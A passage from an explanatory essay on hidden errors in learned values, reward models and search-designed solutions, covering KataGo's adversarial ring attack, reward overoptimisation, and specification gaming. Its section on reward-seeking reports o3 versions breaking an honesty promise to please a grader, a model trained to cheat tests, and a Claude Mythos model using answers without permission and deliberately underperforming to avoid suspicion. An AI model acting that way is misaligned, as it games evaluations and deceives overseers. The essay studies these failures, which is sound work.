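Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for dying in any way. In the example above, the error for entering lava would change from +0.2 to −1.8. The second agent no longer ended its episodes in lava and was much better at the two hardest achievements, mining a diamond and eating a plant. This is strong evidence that the original rewards caused the behaviour, although each version of the agent came from a single training run.

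### What the Crafter tests can miss

None of the tests of expected order involved lava. The researchers found the behaviour by recording how episodes ended and looking at the values beforehand. A counterfactual test can confirm or reject a rule only after someone has thought of the rule, and testing every situation is impossible. The 12 inventory entries alone allow 4,096 combinations of present and absent items, without counting changes to the map, the agent's health or the creatures nearby.

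A critic could pass the diamond test by scoring each object separately and adding the scores. The test requires the situation with both objects to have the highest value, and a critic that added 1 for a diamond and 1 for a pickaxe would give scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. A test of the interaction would compare how much the diamond changes the value with and without the pickaxe. The study made this kind of comparison for water and food. In 98.47 per cent of cases at low health, visible water raised the value more when the agent was thirsty than when it was not. The figure for food was 99.82 per cent. These results are better evidence than the diamond result that the critic combines facts instead of just adding them up.

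Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains a model of the world, but the Crafter tests examine only inputs and outputs, so they cannot distinguish a simulated future from a stored rule. For example, a single neuron that responds only to a diamond and a pickaxe together, like the second neuron in the exclusive-or network, could pass the diamond test without representing what happens after the agent starts mining. In Sokoban, by contrast, researchers found representations of future moves in the network's activations and changed them.

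All the diamond cases came from moments when the agent was facing a diamond and about to mine it, so they do not show whether the critic recognises that the agent can reach a distant diamond. The researchers removed diamonds by replacing them with stone, which the agent can also mine, so the change was not quite neutral.

Editing can also produce situations that never occurred in training. For example, replacing the inventory in a late situation with one from early in the game may leave the agent surrounded by the results of its work but without the tools that work required. The critic still outputs a value, but this value may reflect how the network generalizes to unfamiliar inputs, and it need not match the values that guide the agent in ordinary play.

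Because Crafter is a simulation, researchers could check some of these cases by letting the agent play on from the edited situation many times and comparing its average reward with the critic's estimate. The comparison would show whether an unexpected value was the critic's mistake or the experimenter's, but it requires a simulator that can start from the edited situation. Gozlan and Goldman's method simulates futures in a similar way and can attach the critic's estimates to each branch.

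## When a learned value is wrong and inspection does not show it

Letting an agent play on from many situations shows how accurate its value estimates are on average. But the agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, which favours options whose estimates are too high. Its estimates can therefore be accurate on average and still be too high for the options it chooses.

### Choosing the highest score

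Suppose ten options are all worth 5, and a network scores them with some random error:

4.2, 5.3, 5.9, 4.6, 6.5, 5.1, 3.7, 4.9, 5.6, 4.2

These scores average 5, so a check for bias would find none. The agent takes the option that scored 6.5 and gets 5, which is 1.5 less than predicted. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is too high by an average of 1.54 among ten scores, 2.51 among a hundred, and 3.24 among a thousand.

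The mistake does no harm here, because every option is equally good. If the options varied in quality as much as the errors vary, the highest of ten scores would be 2.18 above average, and the option with that score would be 1.09 better than average. Half of the apparent gain would be real, and comparing more options would still help.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the quality of most options is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the network scores these options perfectly. One option in a thousand has a quality of −3, but the network scores it 5.

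| Options compared | Average score of the chosen option | Average quality of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.74 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 4.35 | −0.71 |

As the agent chooses from more options, the score of its choice keeps rising, but the quality rises and then falls. A set of ten options almost never includes a bad one that the network scores highly, but a set of a thousand includes at least one 63 per cent of the time, and the agent then almost always picks it. Someone testing the network on random options would need about 700 of them for an even chance of finding one such error.

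### The opponent that beat KataGo

David Wu released KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go, in 2019. It follows AlphaZero's design and learned by playing against itself. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but only with a two-stone handicap in his favour.

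Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win, and learned only from its own side of the games. During its search it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights.

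The first weakness the opponent found was almost a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The opponent beat KataGo, which was playing without search, in 99.9 per cent of games by getting it to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the opponent lost all of the next 1,000 games.

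A new opponent trained against the patched version of KataGo exposed a more serious weakness. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games.

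Training this opponent took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It loses to human amateurs, and it beat KataGo only because KataGo incorrectly evaluated the positions the opponent created.

KataGo's value estimate gave little warning of a loss. In a typical loss, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The opponent's estimate was less confident and changed more slowly. A log of KataGo's predictions would have shown unusually large errors in these games, but only once somebody had produced the games. Players had used KataGo to practise against and to analyse games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

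One member of the team, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the strategy by studying the opponent's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. People have since used the same strategy against other leading Go programs. The deliberate search for failures had found a fault that had not shown up in years of ordinary use.

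### Why KataGo misjudged the rings

Wang and colleagues found the fault before they looked for it inside the network. They compared KataGo's activations on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, so that a ring was complete in one position and broken in the other. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no similar pattern. Training KataGo on ring positions changed its activations in those channels much as breaking the ring did. These results show roughly where the network treats complete and broken rings differently, but not which calculation goes wrong.

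Wu suggested that the error might come from how KataGo counts the empty points around a group. KataGo is a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so information about distant stones has to travel across the board layer by layer. The network might count by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works in a chain with two ends, but in a ring a total could go all the way round and include the same points again, which would make the group look safer than it is. Wu also found that breaking the ring generally corrected the estimate, even when the stones inside it stayed surrounded.

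Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether convolution caused the weakness by training a Go program built on a transformer, where every point on the board can draw directly on every other point. The program played at the level of a strong professional and won two of three games against professionals. But a retrained version of the ring attack beat it in 78 per cent of games, and the original attack, which had never trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of games when the program searched less. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution was not the cause. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore positions that would expose a shared mistake.

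Self-play cannot be the whole explanation either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. The convolutional network still had trouble recognising rings, and the attack had an estimated 70 per cent chance of working against it, compared with 24 per cent for a network that alternated convolutional and transformer blocks. Network design therefore seems to affect how severe the fault is, although the test used a fixed set of 24 attack games, which is easier than facing an opponent that can adapt.

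Large rings that decide a game are rare in both human games and self-play, so a shortage of examples may be the common factor. This shortage may not fully explain the fault, because networks trained on many ring positions still lost to new versions of the attack.

By looking inside the network, Sandmann and colleagues learned more about the failed chess puzzles in the previous section, some of which were immediate checkmates. But those puzzles had known solutions, so the researchers could collect the network's failures before inspecting it. Nobody had a list of Go positions that KataGo misjudged until an opponent produced such positions.

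### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's training started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from ring positions, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original attack had almost stopped working and lost all 50 games against one version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker began to win again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues did the same with later versions and tested two other repairs, including the transformer.

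| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Games won by an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round repair, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other. The final version of KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against. But a separate attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's training computation, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps. It won only 4 per cent when KataGo used 4,096, so the repair made attacks harder.

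Most of the successful attacks still involved rings, and differed in the size of the ring, its place on the board or the stones inside it. People find these differences trivial, but KataGo did not reliably apply what it had learned from one kind of ring to the others. One attack instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit in a position where a rule against repetition stopped it from recapturing. That attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps.

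Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so Tseng and colleagues think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program completely. The obstacle is finding the attacks. In the nine-round experiment, this took 18 times as much computation as the defence. According to KataGo's training site, the project added stronger networks in March and April 2026, but the win rates in the table are for older ones.

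### How comparisons become a score

Reward models give developers a similar problem, because developers train language models to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. People, or sometimes other AI systems, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns two scores into a probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

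P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73 per cent, and if it scores 3 points more, 95 per cent. Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. With a difference of 1 point, this loss is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B, so training makes a larger correction when the scores put the two answers in the wrong order.

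A reward model trained on human comparisons uses only the difference between two answers' scores to predict which one people will prefer. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions the same, so a single score has no meaning until we compare it with others from the same model. The comparisons cover only the answers people saw. For any other answer, the score depends on how the network generalises, and a language model in training can produce answers quite unlike the ones people compared.

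### Where a higher score stops helping

Measuring how far a reward model's scores depart from human judgement during training takes a great many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) avoided this by using a "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers trained a second reward model on the gold model's comparisons, then optimised a language model against the second model's scores, either by reinforcement learning or by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. They could then check each stage of optimisation against the gold model.

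The gold score rose at first and then fell as optimisation went on, even though the optimisation was still aimed at raising the second model's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for this curve as

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained language model and the original, so d is a measure of how far training has moved the model. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the number of comparisons. If α is 3 and β is 1, for example, R reaches its highest value of about 7.4 when d is about 7.4. It falls back to zero when d is about 20, so a developer who kept optimising that long would lose the whole gain.

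The 2024 paper found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured quality using GPT-4's judgements. The formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic curve in d did too, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem, although smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

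*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments did not produce a clear rule for how the curve changes with the amount of comparison data. A developer therefore cannot use them to calculate how many more comparisons would make a given amount of optimisation safe.

Testing against a separate measure of quality revealed these faults, without anyone inspecting the networks. The reward model's own score could not have revealed them, because training raises that score. The gold model is also only a stand-in, and the results would not show any mistakes it shares with the second reward model.

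### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for errors without deciding beforehand what kind to expect. They took ten openly available reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of a public ranking, and used each one to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma, including words, parts of words, emoji and pieces of computer code.

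The highest-scoring answers varied a lot, even between two models from the same developer. In one, they included "LOVE" and "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. In the other, they included "freedom" and "opportunity". The lowest-scoring answers differed even more. They were mostly slurs and words about violence in the first model and mostly fragments of code in the second. Developers who used the two models interchangeably would train their language models towards different values.

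Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for groups of people. "Blacks" ranked near the bottom in the first model, and "homosexuals" did in the second. Christian and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to be harmless. If a group's name appears mostly in answers that people rejected as hateful, the reward model may learn to lower the score for the name itself.

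Christian and colleagues found other oddities when they changed the question. A good answer to "What is the best thing ever?" should usually be a bad answer when "best" is replaced with "worst", but "sonder" and the noncommittal "depends" scored well on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers allowed for how positive each word was, this preference was still clear in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". It may come from the language models that the reward models were built on, which had learned to predict common words.

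One-word answers to an odd question are far from what a reward model normally scores, and a low score for a fragment of code does no harm. The low scores for groups of people are more worrying. Christian and colleagues found similar biases in longer answers, which they had to search for with an optimiser because even the smaller vocabulary allows more than 16 billion two-token answers.

Unlike the Crafter tests, trying every answer does not require anyone to guess the fault in advance. Probably nobody would have thought to test "sonder". As in the Crafter tests, Christian and colleagues got their result by testing, without needing to look at activations or weights.

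### Serving the user or pleasing the grader

A language model can also learn to favour something its developers did not intend. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's answers. Whenever the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to do what users want will behave the same way as a model that tries to get a high score. Developers therefore cannot tell from good behaviour in training which of the two they have produced.

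Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they made two copies of a model and trained each one further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

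Højmark and colleagues had the model learn the grader's preferences during training, hoping to avoid two problems with putting them in the prompt. A capable model might not believe such a prompt, or might recognise it as a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did treat one conflict between a grader and a user as a test, and wrote the code the user would prefer.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could finish its coding work only by breaking that promise.

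| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. In the earlier version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its previous level, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. But that effect should have been about the same for both sets, so it cannot easily explain why the difference grew so much.

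Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding tests in which the conflict was over harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. As training went on, the model's choices increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two parties other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little. It is therefore unlikely that later versions were simply more influenced by any documents they trained on.

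Another experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Extra training had taught one version to cheat on tests for a higher reward. The documents shifted the unmodified model's behaviour towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model's by 86. The method therefore detected a tendency the researchers already knew about.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals the same thing. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But in tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of cases and acted to suit it in 39 to 42 per cent. A model can act on a belief about the grader without writing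 it down, and its written reasoning often does not correspond clearly to its actions. Højmark and colleagues also mention evidence of such reasoning that researchers could recover only from a model's internal activations, so inspection can add something here. However, a counterfactual test of the model's beliefs revealed the change over o3's training.

The o3 versions tested had no safety training, so the results do not apply directly to the model OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues are not confident that safety training would remove the tendency. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for breaking promises, it may learn only that graders penalise broken promises in that kind of situation, and keep following the grader in others.

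The experiment also does not show why a model follows the grader. It might seek high scores for their own sake or to avoid being changed by further training, and both would produce the same gap between the two copies. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. To tell them apart, researchers would need situations in which the motives lead to different behaviour, just as Højmark and colleagues needed one in which the grader rewarded something different from what the developers wanted.

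## Solutions that work and surprise their designers

The program that beat KataGo used a strategy that people had missed in years of using KataGo. The program's developers were looking for a flaw, but engineers use similar searches to design circuits and scientific instruments. Some of the resulting designs outperform expert designs and look nothing like them. An unusual design can be an advance, but it can also depend on conditions in the laboratory where the search ran, or score well because of an error in the scoring method.

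### Why a search finds designs that people miss

Engineers keep a design manageable by limiting how its parts affect one another. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how designers usually break a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict the interactions between those parts, and repeat the process at higher levels. The result is close to what Simon called a nearly decomposable system. Without these restrictions, someone designing a chip on paper would have to consider coupled equations for every piece of metal and silicon on it.

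The restrictions also rule out designs that would work. A search needs only candidates and a score, not these restrictions. Unless the score or the choice of building blocks favours tidy designs, a tangled design has the same chance as a modular or symmetrical one. Any effect that raises a candidate's score helps it survive, even one that an engineer would have treated as a nuisance.

A search can also change several coupled parts at once, whereas an engineer tuning by hand usually changes one. Suppose a design with two settings scores 5. Changing only the first lowers the score to 3, and changing only the second lowers it to 4, but changing both raises it to 8. If the separate effects simply added, changing both would give 2, so the interaction contributes +6. An engineer who tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 5. A search that sometimes makes both changes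 together can reach 8, although it too can get stuck if an improvement requires many simultaneous changes.

In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch writes that automated design has "biases distinct from those of human experts". One source of bias is that people choose the building blocks, and a search can produce only what those blocks can form.

### Thompson's circuit

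In 1996 Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells software can rewire, and limited the search to a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while the waves repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second. The circuit had no clock or outside components for measuring time, and many people thought the task impossible.

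Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which specified a way to wire the cells. The equipment loaded each string onto the real chip and tested it for five seconds. The algorithm copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 from high-scoring strings, often by joining parts of two, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes in each. Five thousand generations took about 250,000 tests, or two weeks of continuous measurement.

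The score was

|k₁A₁ − k₂A₁₀|

where A₁ and A₁₀ are the average output readings for the slow and fast waves. Setting both constants to 1 would have been simplest. But the equipment read the two waves slightly differently, by about 0.7 per cent, so a circuit that merely copied its input to its output got a small positive score. Searches settled on these useless circuits and could not get past them, until Thompson chose constants that gave a plain copy a score of zero.

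The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 2,550, the outputs had shapes that Thompson thought a digital designer would find absurd, because the logic gates were working as analogue amplifiers. After about 4,100 generations, the circuit worked perfectly. Thompson did not compare it with a human design. He thought it used much less silicon than a person would need, but conceded that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

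To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held them at constant values, much as researchers ablate parts of a neural network. He could hold all but 32 of the 100 cells constant without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output. Holding one of these constant severely impaired the circuit's performance, although no other cell used the result it calculated. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

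In the ablations, fixing certain cells one at a time had effects too small for the automatic test to detect, but fixing them all together had a noticeable effect. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch the errors.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and won four.

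AlphaGo had a policy network that first learned to predict moves in about 30 million positions from human games. Further training came from self-play. To choose a move, the program searched through possible continuations, and at each step it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimated value of the continuations tried after that move, and P is the probability the policy network gives the move. N is the number of tries from the position, n is the number that began with that move, and c is a constant. At first P steers the search towards moves a person might play, but its influence on any one move fades as that move is tried more often.

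For example, let c be 5 and N be 10,000. A natural move with a P of 0.3 that the search has tried 6,000 times gets a bonus of 0.025, while an untried move with a P of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 0.05. If the two moves otherwise look equally good, the search tries the strange one and returns to it if the results are better.

On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to a white stone on the fourth. Players generally avoided this because it seemed to give the opponent too much secure territory along the side. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game. David Silver, who led the project, later reported that the network had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000.

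That figure measures how unusual the move was, and a terrible move can have the same probability. In the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, Lee played a move that AlphaGo's network had also rated at about one in 10,000. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at 70 per cent on the next move, and that the estimate did not drop until eight moves later.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

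A gravitational wave slightly stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in another. The American observatory LIGO detects this by comparing laser light that has travelled along two perpendicular four-kilometre arms. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; final version in *Physical Review X*, 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for more sensitive detector layouts.

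Layouts are hard to search because they differ in discrete ways, such as whether a mirror is present. Krenn and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter or a one-way optical device surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all light through has the same effect as no mirror, so gradually changing its transparency can turn one layout into another. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 adjustable parameters, including mirror masses, distances and laser powers.

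The program ran 1,000 optimisations in parallel. Each used gradients and an estimate of curvature to adjust all the numbers together, with a little noise to help it escape poor solutions. Another routine removed components that had no effect. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours. The best designs improved in sudden jumps separated by long periods of little progress.

As a baseline, Krenn and colleagues optimised more than 50 parameters of Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, for each target. A new design therefore had to beat the best version of the human layout they could find, and more than 50 new designs did so in simulation.

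| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity over re-optimised Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

These are the gains at the most favourable frequencies. The average gain was only 1.6 for supernovae and 4.1 for neutron-star mergers. The gain for mergers could matter a great deal, because a detector that reaches 4.1 times as far covers about 69 times the volume of space (4.1³).

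Most of the designs the researchers examined share an unusual layout, in which laser beams typically enter from the far ends of the arms. In LIGO, a single beam enters at the corner where the arms meet, and a beam splitter divides it between them. The general-purpose design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser.

Light then leaves the corner through two exits. If the two lasers are exactly out of step, the laser light has opposite signs at the two exits, but the gravitational-wave signal has the same sign at both. Covering one exit with a mirror makes the laser light cancel at the other exit while the signals add up. Engineers also have one fewer quantity to control. Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders, had proposed a similar arrangement decades earlier.

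### Princeton's wireless chips

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton uses deep learning to design the metal patterns on wireless chips. One project needed an amplifier for frequencies from about 30 to 100 GHz, and the pattern that carries power out of it had to lose little of that power over the whole range. Engineers normally start with a known arrangement of parts and tune it. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect such an arrangement to be close to the best possible.

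In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta design antennas by dividing a surface into 12 × 12 pixels. If each pixel is either metal or bare, there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Simulating the electromagnetic fields of every candidate would take too long, so they ran 428,000 simulations in advance and trained a neural network to predict the results. With this network, a genetic algorithm can score about 4,000 patterns in less than a second and run for 100 generations in about two minutes.

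For the amplifier, the deep-learning method produced a pattern that the 2023 paper calls "seemingly arbitrary-looking". Liu, Karahan and Sengupta (2022) reported that the amplifier's frequency range was wider than that of any published silicon amplifier with a peak efficiency above 20 per cent. But another amplifier on Princeton's publication list, described in *A 30-97 GHz Psat,3dB Broadband PA with 18.5-21.5dBm Psat and 18-26% PAE* (2022), did slightly better on every main figure. It uses the same 90-nanometre silicon-germanium technology and a network of stubs, short side branches that are a standard tool of circuit design.

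| | Deep-learning layout | Stub layout |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency range | 30–94 GHz | 30–97 GHz |
| Maximum output power | 47–89 mW | 71–141 mW |
| Efficiency | 16–24.7% | 18–26% |

The comparison is rough because the amplifiers may also differ in their transistor circuits, but it provides no evidence that the strange layout was better than a familiar one. The clearer benefit was speed. According to Princeton's announcement, as published by Wireless Design Online (2025), the design took hours instead of weeks. Sengupta said of the group's structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". Some of the system's designs are faulty and people have to correct them, according to the same announcement.

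### Three things that surprise can mean

A solution is surprising when it differs from what people expected, whether or not it is good. To judge its quality, they need to distinguish its score from what they wanted, and the conditions of the search from the conditions of use.

| Kind of surprise | Score in the search | Real performance during the search | Real performance in use |
|---|---|---|---|
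| Better solution | High | High | High |
| Fragile solution | High | High | Low |
| Exploit of the measure | High | Low | Low |

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of stories that Joel Lehman and colleagues got from researchers in the field, includes several surprises of the first and third kinds. One search looked for ways a six-legged robot could walk with its feet touching the ground for different shares of the time. The researchers assumed that a share of zero was impossible, but the search found a gait that met their request as stated, in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

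Other searches found solutions that scored well without doing what their designers intended. When Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, some evolved to be tall and fall over, which moved them quickly for a moment. A program for braking landing aircraft was supposed to use as little force as possible. It applied so much force that the number overflowed, and the simulator recorded a force near zero.

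Thompson's circuit is the best example of a fragile solution. It worked, but it relied on physical details that could differ on another chip. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designer wants. Thompson wanted to see what a search could do with the physics of real silicon, but a manufacturer would want every copy to work.

The collection cannot show how common each kind is, because researchers sent in stories they found memorable. According to the collection, surprises rarely fit the standard scientific narrative, and researchers usually fix the bug and carry on.

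Designers can mistake an exploit for a better solution. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster programs for graphics chips. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users soon tested the programs and found that one supposedly about 150 times faster was about three times slower.

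Sakana confirmed that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code. A program could skip calculations and still pass because its output reused memory that already contained the correct answer. The company had to revise its results. The Crafter agent's walks into lava also scored highly because the reward left something out, but in that case the researchers noticed the behaviour themselves.

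### Telling them apart

Changing the conditions can show that a solution is fragile. Thompson's circuit worked over the 10 °C range the chip was exposed to during the search, but made brief errors at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit from the final population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. To get more robust circuits, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

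An independent measure can expose an exploit, as it did with reward models, and the measure can be simple. Krenn and colleagues scored their detectors at 100 frequencies because, with fewer, the search placed narrow resonances exactly at the scored frequencies. With ten test frequencies, a design could be 100 times more sensitive than Voyager at those ten and worse everywhere else. Checking the frequencies in between would reveal this.

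A search can also produce solutions that pass a repeated test but behave differently outside it. In another story from the 2018 collection, Charles Ofria wanted to prevent simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms then evolved to stop reproducing in the test environment, where the inputs were different, and to reproduce quickly outside it. When a test helps decide which candidates survive, designers need a separate test that has not been used in the search.

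Building a solution in the real world tests whether the simulator left out something important, and would have caught the aircraft program immediately. But it does not correct a bad scoring rule. Thompson measured every candidate on real hardware, and the scoring still favoured plain copies of the input.

| Case | Changed conditions | Independent measure | Physical construction |
|---|---|---|---|
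| Thompson's circuit | Partly passed: good over 10 °C, worse elsewhere on the chip | Passed: correct output on an oscilloscope | Passed on one chip |
| Move 37 | Passed as part of a game against a new opponent | Only the result of the whole game | Does not apply |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | Mostly passed in simulation | Partly passed: later noise calculations forced changes | Not built |
| Princeton's amplifier | Passed with signals in one band and in three at once | Passed: the amplifier's own output, not the network's prediction | Passed |

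AlphaGo was trained to win games, which was also what its designers wanted, so there was little room for it to exploit a flaw in its training score. But winning a game is weak evidence that any single move was good. A better test of move 37 would be to have a different strong program play many games from the same position, some starting with move 37 and others with the best alternative, and compare the results.

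The amplifier worked in every test, but the stub design makes it doubtful that the amplifier outperforms human work. Thompson's circuit also works, but nobody knows how it would compare with human designs.

The detectors have the largest reported gains over a human design and the least physical evidence. Krenn and colleagues shifted the designs' parameters by up to 1 per cent, then retuned the settings operators could adjust, such as laser power. This recovered most of the lost sensitivity, though a few components would need very precise manufacture. A later calculation showed that heat in the mirror coatings would cause unacceptable noise in the simplified designs that used very short cavities, so the researchers raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised again. The general-purpose design still needs better coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies.

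Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a project page from Adhikari's group, lists effects that the search still omits, including vibration in the mirrors' suspensions and the difficulty of keeping the mirrors aligned. According to the page, adding these effects could change which layouts are best.

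## What people can learn from a solution nobody designed

Physicists could explain the main trick in the computer-designed gravitational-wave detectors because it used optics they already knew. When people can't translate a machine's solution into familiar ideas, they have to decide whether it is enough that the solution works. A small network that does arithmetic is one of the few cases where the translation is nearly complete.

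### Addition with sines and cosines

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. A clock does the same with 12, so 7 + 8 gives 3. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7. It learned to turn each number into an angle and add by rotation, whereas a programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more.

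A 12-hour clock is small enough to work through. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes an angle A of 210 degrees and 8 becomes an angle B of 240 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.87 and −0.5 for A, and −0.5 and −0.87 for B. The identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

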